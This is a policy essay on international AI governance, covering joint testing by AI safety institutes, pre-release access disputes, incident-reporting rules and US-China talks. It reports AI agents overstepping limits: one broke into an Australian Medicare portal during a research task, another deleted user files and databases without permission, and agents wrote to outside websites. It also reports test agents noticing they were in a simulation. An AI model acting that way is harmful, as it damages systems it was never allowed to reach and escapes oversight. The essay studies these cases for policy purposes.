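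Scoring caused more trouble than translation. Another AI model marked each answer as acceptable or not, and people from the institutes then marked the same answers. The human and AI markings differed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, most often when the tested model had opened with a warning and then helped anyway. In one prompt, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The tested model gave practical advice with some cautions. The AI judge marked the answer acceptable because of the cautions, while the human marker thought the detail encouraged the test.

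The same prompt can also test different things in different countries. One prompt used T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* to test whether the model would infringe copyright. The Canadian team pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so reproducing the poem there would not be infringement. A treaty body could solve this by testing only for abilities that are dangerous everywhere, such as breaking into computers, but that would leave out many harms that matter locally.

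### Agents and the number of attempts

Agents made joint testing harder. In the third exercise, published in July 2025, Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led tests on hacking. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the stronger of two agents passed between 33% and 57% of the fraud and leak tasks, depending on the language, and the weaker one passed between 14% and 35%.

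These figures don't measure quite the same thing as the February results, so the contrast is less alarming than it looks. An agent could fail by carrying out a harmful instruction, refusing a harmless task or not managing to use its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out roughly 30% of the harmless tasks. A pass rate of 23% therefore doesn't show that an agent did harm in the other 77% of cases. The automated judges were also less reliable than before, disagreeing with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

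Seah and colleagues counted at least seven cases in English alone in which an agent seemed to notice that it was in a simulation. In one, the agent was asked to apply for an American social security number under a false identity. It complied, but advised people to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". More realistic imitations of websites and tools should reduce the problem, but nothing in the tools seems to have revealed the simulation in this case.

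The hacking tests came closest to a shared method. The British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open models on 119 puzzles in which an agent must break into a practice system. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms this division of work. The three first agreed on common settings: ten attempts at each puzzle, the same tools, the same degree of randomness in the model's answers and a cap of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Each institute then changed one setting at a time.

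Most changes made little difference. More randomness hurt one model and didn't affect the other, and doubling the token cap barely helped. The choice of puzzles mattered most. Of the 79 puzzles in the easier set, one model solved 39 in some but not all of its ten attempts, and the other did the same with 45. Whether a model counts as able to hack a system therefore depends on how many tries it gets. A patient attacker needs only one success, so negotiators would probably want to count a puzzle as solved if any attempt works, but they would still have to agree on the number of attempts.

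### Who runs the tests

Adan and colleagues reviewed the published record of each member's role in the three exercises and found that the institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the scoring tools. Kenya and Canada have no documented runs. For the third exercise, Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, which Singapore ran and scored. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya had no control over the judges, and India, where most speakers of Telugu and Hindi live, is not in the network.

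Adan and colleagues want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead part of the work. It is unclear from the records whether Kenya or Canada would have preferred a different role. Running everything in one place keeps the settings uniform, but a government that cannot repeat a test has to take the result on trust. That may be acceptable between Canada and Singapore, but it would hardly be so between the United States and China if a company's permission to release its model depended on the result.

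The United States helped lead the pilot but did not take part in the third exercise. The other institutes still used CAISI's code for the harder hacking puzzles.

### Access by voluntary agreement

Nothing in the reports suggests that any joint exercise used an unreleased model. Institutes get access to those through separate agreements with developers. Britain's institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements with the major companies (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access too (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). These agreements also cover tests after release (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

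This access can go well beyond what customers get. CyberScoop, an American cybersecurity news site, reported that developers including OpenAI had given the British and American institutes access to models, training data and the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. Testers with access to the classifiers can look for weaknesses in the safeguards as well as in the model.

The institutes publish less than they learn. Canada's institute has argued for openness about the purpose and method of a test, combined with "selective disclosure", in which evaluators withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or bypass a safeguard. Developers could also train a model on published test questions, which would make its later scores worthless. These are good reasons for secrecy, but the joint exercises withheld more than they require. Vij and colleagues named their two models without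 revealing which got which score, and Seah and colleagues did not name theirs at all. That does little harm in an exercise about method, but a government could not restrict a product based on a finding that does not identify it.

### The American block on British testing

A voluntary agreement between a company and a foreign government lasts only as long as the company's own government allows it. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for review 30 days before release, the Californian television station KEYT reported. The same month, his administration asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request before a release.

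The Commerce Department had meanwhile used export controls against Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the administration blocked two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and restored access only after weeks of negotiation. A White House official still described companies' participation as "voluntary", but after the export ban a developer would have had good reason to treat a request as more than optional.

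Britain's institute did not get Mythos 5.1 in September. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that a senior American official gave the reason as "they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* adds that the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models.

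A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In public, the British government did not mention a block and stressed that it was working closely with Washington and the companies. The request probably explains why Mythos 5.1 was missing, but this is unproven because Anthropic gave no public reason for limiting the model to American organisations. The policy did not always keep the British institute from testing models before release, since it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Americans may have finished testing Astra first.

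In October, The Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the policy after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. NDTV Profit published Bloomberg's follow-up report as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Narayan said in a speech that Britain had worked with the US government "to retain access", and that the institute was now testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list them all, so it is unclear whether they include Mythos 5.1. Bloomberg quoted no American official on the reversal. When asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

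The American concern was reasonable. A model that finds unknown flaws in software is dangerous to share before anyone has fixed them, and a foreign testing agency is one more place from which it could leak. But the block also removed an outside check on some of the world's most capable models while the US government was deciding for itself whether they were safe to release. It shut out a close ally whose institute Bloomberg describes as the best funded of its kind.

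### Measurements for a future limit

Negotiators who wanted to limit dangerous hacking ability could reuse much of the work from these exercises. They could define the ability as the share of a fixed set of puzzles that a model solves within a fixed number of attempts, under settings that several institutes have already tried. They could also handle disputes by exchanging code and logs, which is how the pilot teams settled most of their GSM8K disagreement within about two months. That exchange was easy because anyone could download the model and the questions covered school maths. Doing the same with an unreleased model and real hacking tools would require each side to reveal secrets to the other.

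More exercises of this kind would improve the measurements but would not give any institute a right to access the model. Outside the EU, where the Commission can evaluate models under the AI Act, the testing agreements described here depend on consent. A developer with something to hide can decline, and a developer that wants to cooperate may face objections from its government. A treaty would have to create a duty to submit models. Its drafters would also have to decide, as the White House did for itself in September, whether a developer's home government may test first and control when others can test.

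## How companies and states report risks and incidents

Governments that cannot test a model can still ask its developer for information about it. Reporting is a form of joint study because it gives several governments the same facts without imposing limits on anyone. A company can report that its safeguards are weak, or that one of its AI agents broke into someone's computers, and continue training and selling models.

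Some reports describe routine practice, such as how a developer looks for dangerous abilities before release, and others describe specific incidents. The international scheme that companies have actually used, which the OECD runs for the G7, collects reports on practice, which are less embarrassing for companies to write than incident reports.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima code. They then asked the OECD to find a way to monitor who followed it. The resulting common questionnaire opened on 7 February 2025, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Perset and Fialho Esposito reviewed the early answers for the OECD in 2025, covering risk identification and management among other subjects. The code also deals with security, transparency,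 the labelling of AI-made content and safety research.

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025, according to its announcement, *A milestone in international AI transparency*. Perset and Fialho Esposito worked from 20, and the OECD now counts 25 for the whole first round. Participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Japanese firms such as NTT and Fujitsu. According to EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, a repost of the OECD's press release, the reviewers found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately attack a model. But the reviewers relied on what companies chose to report about themselves, and companies with poor practices had no reason to volunteer.

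A second version of the questionnaire followed on 28 May 2026. The OECD (2026) said that more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it. The list includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP, the clothes retailer Zalando and a preparatory school. Anthropic and Google reported in the first round but are not on the list, though they may have filed since. Meta, xAI and all of the large Chinese developers are also absent. The OECD wanted more small and medium-sized firms to take part and seems to have succeeded, but reports from firms that only use AI add little to what governments know about frontier models.

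The OECD's next review draws on reports that arrived by 1 September 2026. The OECD has begun publishing the review in instalments, first *Inside AI risk management* and then *Governing agentic AI*, which covers how organisations control their AI agents.

Organisations attest that their information is true "to the best of their knowledge", according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, and renew it at least once a year. They do not have to prove their answers. The OECD publishes the answers in full under the organisation's name, but CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* points out that being listed is neither an endorsement nor a certification. The OECD also warns that taking part does not mean an organisation complies with any other set of rules. Publication still puts some pressure on companies, because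 a former employee or a journalist can compare their answers with what happened.

The answers are also hard to compare. Many of the first questions were open-ended, so two developers could both say they test for hacking ability even if one spent a weekend on it and the other six months. Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's policy observatory, summarised proposals for more structured guidance, tools to filter the reports, and clearer information on auditing, so that readers could distinguish what a company does from what it intends to do. The second version has a tighter structure and separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers. Readers should be able to compare OpenAI with Mistral directly, though they still won't know whether either company's answers are complete.

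### What counts as an incident

When an AI agent has just broken into a government's computers, the government needs an incident report, because an annual account of procedures is no help. States first have to agree on what counts as an incident.

The OECD's 2024 paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* calls an event an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, human rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm, but hasn't, is a hazard. In 2025 the OECD added a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing incidents in the same terms everywhere. Any government may adopt the framework, but companies don't have to use it.

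EU law uses a narrower definition that covers only serious incidents, and the AI Act imposes two separate duties to report them. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to notify national market surveillance authorities, the agencies that police product safety. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report to the European Commission's AI Office. *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, by the law firm Freshfields, lists the purposes of the Article 73 duty as early warning, accountability, timely correction and transparency.

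| | OECD definitions and common framework | EU, high-risk systems (Article 73) | EU, most powerful models (Article 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Any of the listed harms; hazards have their own category | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | Same harms |
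| Who must tell whom | Nobody | Provider tells the authority of the member state where the incident happened | Provider tells the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | None | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days |
| Publication | Depends on the government that uses the form | No general duty to publish reports | No general duty to publish reports |
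| Notice to states outside the EU | None required | None required | None required |

The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice about draft guidance on Article 73, says the duty in that article applies from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had since postponed its main rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 73 will therefore probably have little to apply to until then, but Article 55 already applies.

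Companies and governments in any country can use the OECD's terms because they carry no obligation. The EU AI Act requires foreign companies that sell in Europe to report to European authorities, but it does not require those authorities to pass the information to governments outside the Union. A company can therefore comply fully with EU law without telling a country outside the Union that its system caused damage there.

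The OECD compiles its public incident monitor from press articles and needs no reports from companies. A typical entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), covers developers' complaints that the model had deleted files and whole databases without permission. The OECD warns readers not to treat such entries as its official view. The reported deletions would clearly count as an incident under the OECD's definition. It is less clear whether a lost database is "serious harm to property" under EU law, and a provider would have to make that judgement about its own product within days.

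AI incidents and hazards reported in the media rose from an average of 92 a month in 2022 to 324 in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*, a machine-written summary of a speech. Some of that rise must reflect growing AI use and journalists' growing interest. A count based on press reports also misses anything companies keep private.

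### An OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it in September. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, reconstructs most of what happened in between from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that were later tabled in parliament.

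OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After trying and failing to get non-public data from another government institute, it turned to the Medicare portal, where it found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

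| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and tells the national cyber security agency | 88 |
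| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces it | 97 |

OpenAI took 54 days to notice that its agent had breached an Australian government health portal, and another 29 to report it by email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay and wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

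None of the existing schemes clearly required that email. Companies report on their practices yearly under the Hiroshima framework, so OpenAI could have filed a complete report without mentioning the portal. Under the OECD's definitions, the breach was perhaps an incident, but it looks more like a hazard because there was no known harm, and nobody has to report either. The OECD's monitor could hardly have picked up the case before the press reported it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, now lists it as Incident 1707, dated 18 June, which was still the date in America.

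Article 73 of the EU's AI Act probably did not require a report, because a research agent of this kind is not obviously a high-risk system and the incident happened outside the Union. Article 55 is more relevant because it covers providers of very powerful models, including OpenAI. The code of practice OpenAI has signed sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, including cyberattacks. Counting from 12 August, a report would have been due by 17 August, 24 days before the email to Services Australia. But the agent ran on a prototype, and the act's duties concern models that companies place on the European market. The Commission treats development before release as part of a model's life, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the duties applied. They could also argue about whether reading file names and aggregate statistics counts as a serious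 breach. Even if OpenAI lost both arguments, its report would have gone to Brussels rather than to Australia.

The company's home country did not require it to notify Australia either. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* reports that the United States has no general requirement for companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour, although members of Congress have introduced a bill. California has required large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office since January 2026. The state's definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it probably excludes the Medicare breach.

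Australian law had the same gap. Its privacy rules require the organisation that holds personal data to report a breach, but here that organisation was unaware of the incident, and the agent had apparently seen no personal data. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to tell the authorities. According to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a press report reposted by HeadTopics, the agent broke no current law, and police did not investigate because they had received no formal report of a crime.

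Kwon said OpenAI delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first and because its staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter for their technical counterparts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him as saying that the company had been trying "to come up with a standard" for its voluntary notices. It had already promised to publish one. On 5 September, after researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki, OpenAI acknowledged that it had kept quiet about agents that wrote to outside websites. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), it said it would issue rules within weeks for disclosing such behaviour. By then, the Medicare breach had been in OpenAI's records for more than three weeks.

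A legal deadline that runs from the day a company learns of an incident could have removed most of the 29-day delay in reporting, but only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI learned of the breach. OpenAI found it through a review of old training and evaluation runs that began after the Hugging Face incident, and has since told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Kwon said the company now monitors models in real time during training and had informed the state of New South Wales of another hack within 48 hours.

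### The scientists' letter of October 2026

On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry of serious security incidents. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, and Yoshua Bengio signed. The signatories think that the registry should eventually be public and that companies' voluntary commitments are not enough, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

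Containment here means restricting what a system can reach and do. The letter proposes that developers keep frontier models off outside networks at first, under independent oversight, and build more reliable barriers instead of trusting a model to behave as intended. It acknowledges that a model often needs outside connections to be useful, and proposes common rules for allowing them. According to Arab 48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026), which counted 406 signatures on the letter, developers would have to report containment failures to the new body. This threshold is lower than the EU's because an escape would count even if it harmed nobody. OpenAI would presumably have had to report the Medicare breach.

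The letter creates no such body and gives nobody power over a laboratory. It proposes developing the plan with governments and experts in AI and cybersecurity, so it leaves open who would run the registry and what would happen to a company that did not report.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Reuters four days before the letter appeared that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of rogue AI systems. Her view is reasonable for Europe, because a second regime could duplicate the duties that the act already places on developers. But the act did not require OpenAI to tell the Australian government anything.

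Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the main prize in computing, with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks from AI. The people who wrote the letter partly agree. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, a report by the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET, quotes them as calling some incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" that better procedures could have prevented. If LeCun is right, there is less reason to build a new international authority, but a registry would still be worth having because engineers can learn from each other's failures without agreeing on whether AI threatens humanity.

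Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who signed the letter, compared the registry to the way the aviation industry studies accidents. He added that countries can cooperate on reporting without adopting the same regulations. AI lacks the international reporting rules that aviation has. Under an annex to the 1944 Chicago Convention, the state where an aircraft crashes must promptly notify the states where it was registered, designed and built, and the purpose of the investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. A state would almost certainly notice a crash on its territory, but Australia did not notice the agent in its portal, so a treaty on AI incidents would have to make the developer or its government send the first notice to the affected country.

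### Plans since the breach

Australia plans to require AI companies to report incidents without waiting for an international registry. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review, including a duty to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that a new regulator will be able to impose significant penalties and run its own evaluations of models. The government plans to introduce a bill in parliament in 2027.

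According to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*, companies in Australia would have to inform the affected parties within a fixed period, whose length the government had not decided, and those that report in time can expect some protection from penalties. That protection is sensible, because a company that expects a fine for every honest report will be tempted to investigate less. However, it could also let a careless developer escape punishment by reporting promptly.

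OpenAI and Anthropic had both said they would welcome such a duty. Both also hope to use large data centres that developers plan to build in Australia, which still need the Australian government's approval. This gives the government some leverage to make an American company comply. A small country with no data centres to approve would have much less leverage, and would gain more from an international rule.

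Singapore has proposed a smaller step that could start sooner, a voluntary trial of incident reporting. CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* says interested countries would agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then test ways of exchanging it securely. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong raised the idea on 28 October at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission, which the leaders of Norway and Finland held to follow up their September call for control of frontier AI. Wong wants the trial to come before any "elaborate new international architecture".

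His proposal would also collect reports from governments and businesses that use frontier models. He noted that these users run into serious failures and near misses too, although most knowledge about the models' safety comes from their developers. Reports from users would give governments a check on what developers tell them, but would not have helped in the Medicare case, because only OpenAI knew about the breach until it sent the email. The pilot would also need developers to take part, either voluntarily or under a reporting duty like the one Australia is drafting. The United States and China, where most of those developers are based, have so far planned only a channel of their own for incident warnings.

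## How the United States and China came to discuss AI risks

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in May 2024. In September 2026, after a change of American president, the two countries' leaders agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for incident warnings. Only a few sentences of the agreement deal with AI.

### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to China's account, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, the Chinese diplomat Yang Tao co-chaired the meeting with Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council. China also sent people from its science and industry ministries, its economic planning commission, its internet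 regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

The American delegation raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry, above all the export controls on advanced chips. The two delegations issued no joint statement, and no second round followed while Biden was president.

When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge in 2022, so only China's pledge was new. It probably required little change from either side, because neither had shown any wish to let AI make that decision. The pledge is also nearly impossible to verify, since neither government will let the other inspect its nuclear command system.

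AI returned to the agenda when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He said the two countries should work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance. Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising". Stanford's DigiChina project was more guarded. Its introduction to a forum of specialists, in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, referred to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels.

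### Scientists who meet unofficially

Chinese and Western experts discussed these risks for years before their governments did. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing began talks on AI and national security in 2019. In March 2024, two months before the Geneva meeting, another group that included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao met in Beijing and proposed "red lines" for AI development. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

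These scientists went much further than either government has. The two governments did not include the red lines on self-copying and self-improvement in what they announced in September 2026. The unofficial talks on national security had already covered the subject of the Lima pledge, so they may have helped to prepare it. But a shared subject is weak evidence of influence, and governments rarely explain where their wording comes from.

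### A subject for trade negotiators

The September agreement took shape at a trade meeting in New York on 20 September between Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and US trade representative Jamieson Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the economic talks and says in one sentence that the teams also discussed AI. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

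Having trade negotiators lead the AI talks was a change from Geneva, where diplomats and security officials had led them. Trade negotiators meet often and have their presidents' attention, which the Geneva delegations mostly lacked. But they also bargain over tariffs and farm exports, so either government could suspend the AI talks to put pressure on the other over an unrelated issue. A finance minister's staff also don't usually know how to judge whether a model has escaped its test environment.

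### One agreement, two texts

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments then published separate accounts of the results. The table compares their passages on AI, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | AI |
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
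| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed on their establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | Same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |
| Limits on development | None | None |

Both governments refer to a "next" exchange, so they apparently count an earlier one, most likely the New York talks. A session in October would have met the deadline as the United States worded it.

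The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the term SI, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's foreign ministry did not quite confirm this and kept "AI" in its own text. It said it "respects the US side's wording", Mint reported, and suggested that all parties could discuss the terminology further as the technology develops.

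Using the term "super intelligence" in a dialogue is a harmless courtesy to Trump, who prefers it, but a treaty would need to define it. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, whereas Trump uses it for AI in general. Depending on which meaning the negotiators chose, a ban on unsafe "super intelligence" could cover a customer-service chatbot or exclude every system now on sale.

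### What happened in November

Bessent described the American plans on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes his prepared remarks, in which he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He was more tentative about testing, saying only that the United States expected to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

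In a modest exchange about testing, the two sides could compare how many attempts they give a model at each task or how they score its answers, much as the international network of AI institutes has done without China. They would be far less willing to share tasks that deal with weapons or hacking, because good test questions show which dangers a government is worried about and how well it can detect them.

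Bessent expected the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, to advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He called this one of the trip's major achievements.

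If both governments stand by it, the understanding goes well beyond the Lima pledge, which covered only nuclear weapons. It would also deal with a subject that the UN Panel may not study. But in the remarks quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions", and later of launching a "major military operation". Using a drone that picks its own target during a battle would violate the first version but perhaps not the other two.

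The Chinese account is also vaguer. RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin* (2026), a Polish report on the Chinese foreign ministry's communiqué, mentions keeping AI systems under human control but no separate commitment on military decisions. When that report appeared, the White House had not yet published its own account. Until there is a text, the main evidence for the military agreement is what Bessent said in a television interview.

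It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. The presidents discussed AI that month, and their governments may count that discussion as the exchange. Reports from Shenzhen mention no exchange of testing methods and no separate session of the dialogue, though officials could have held a session in private.

Trade talks have moved faster. A joint Board of Trade, created after the May summit, held its first meeting by video on 13 November and had a working group on agriculture planned, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told the newspaper that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that early results on it could build trust.

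### What an incident channel needs

People have compared the planned channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Setting up the line is easier than knowing when to use it, because a government must first learn that something has gone wrong, normally from a company.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. The United States has no such general rule, and California's covers only the most serious incidents. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, in some cases within an hour. Those rules mainly cover attacks on an operator's own systems, so they may well not apply to a Chinese AI agent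 that breaks into a computer abroad.

If the agent that breached Australia's Medicare portal had entered a Chinese government portal instead, a hotline between Washington and Beijing would have been useless for the 54 days OpenAI took to notice. After that, Washington could have warned Beijing only if OpenAI had chosen to tell the US government.

The governments must also agree on which incidents to warn each other about. Berkowitz, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), noted that it was unclear what would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI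 cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The American proposal in New York was about threats to national security.

The Medicare breach would have met Triolo's test, but almost certainly not Chan's, and probably not the American one. A low threshold also has a drawback, because officials who get a warning every few days may stop treating warnings as urgent. A sensible compromise would be to send minor cases in a monthly list and keep the direct line for ongoing incidents or those the other side could mistake for an attack.

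Triolo says that reading the reports and making decisions about them would probably take dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulators. Possible hosts include the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and China's AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutes founded in 2025. The September texts do not assign the job to either. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should reach both leaders quickly, so the technical staff would need a fast way to alert them.

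Protecting secrets is harder, and Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts depends on it. A useful warning might include the addresses an agent is attacking from, the software flaw it is using and how to block the agent. From the same details, the recipient could learn what the model can do, or its own hackers could learn of a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. Officials could agree in advance on a short form that covers only what the other side needs to defend itself.

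But a short form makes the warning harder to believe. Sisson separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government whose company has lost control of an agent will want to say that the intrusion was an accident, but a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. The recipient could tell the two apart more confidently if it saw the agent's instructions and logs, but the company and its government would be especially reluctant to share them.

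A communication channel, however good, is useful only if both sides answer it. After an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. Both governments seem to recognise the problem. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), they also promised at the September summit to speed up work on military crisis communications.

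On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, the Brazilian magazine Veja reported in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* that the details of the AI channel were not yet settled. The two sides had therefore decided to build the channel and had some institutions that could run it, but they had no public threshold and no agreed rules on secrets. The United States also had no national reporting requirement to supply the channel with information.

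### Whether the talks can lead to limits

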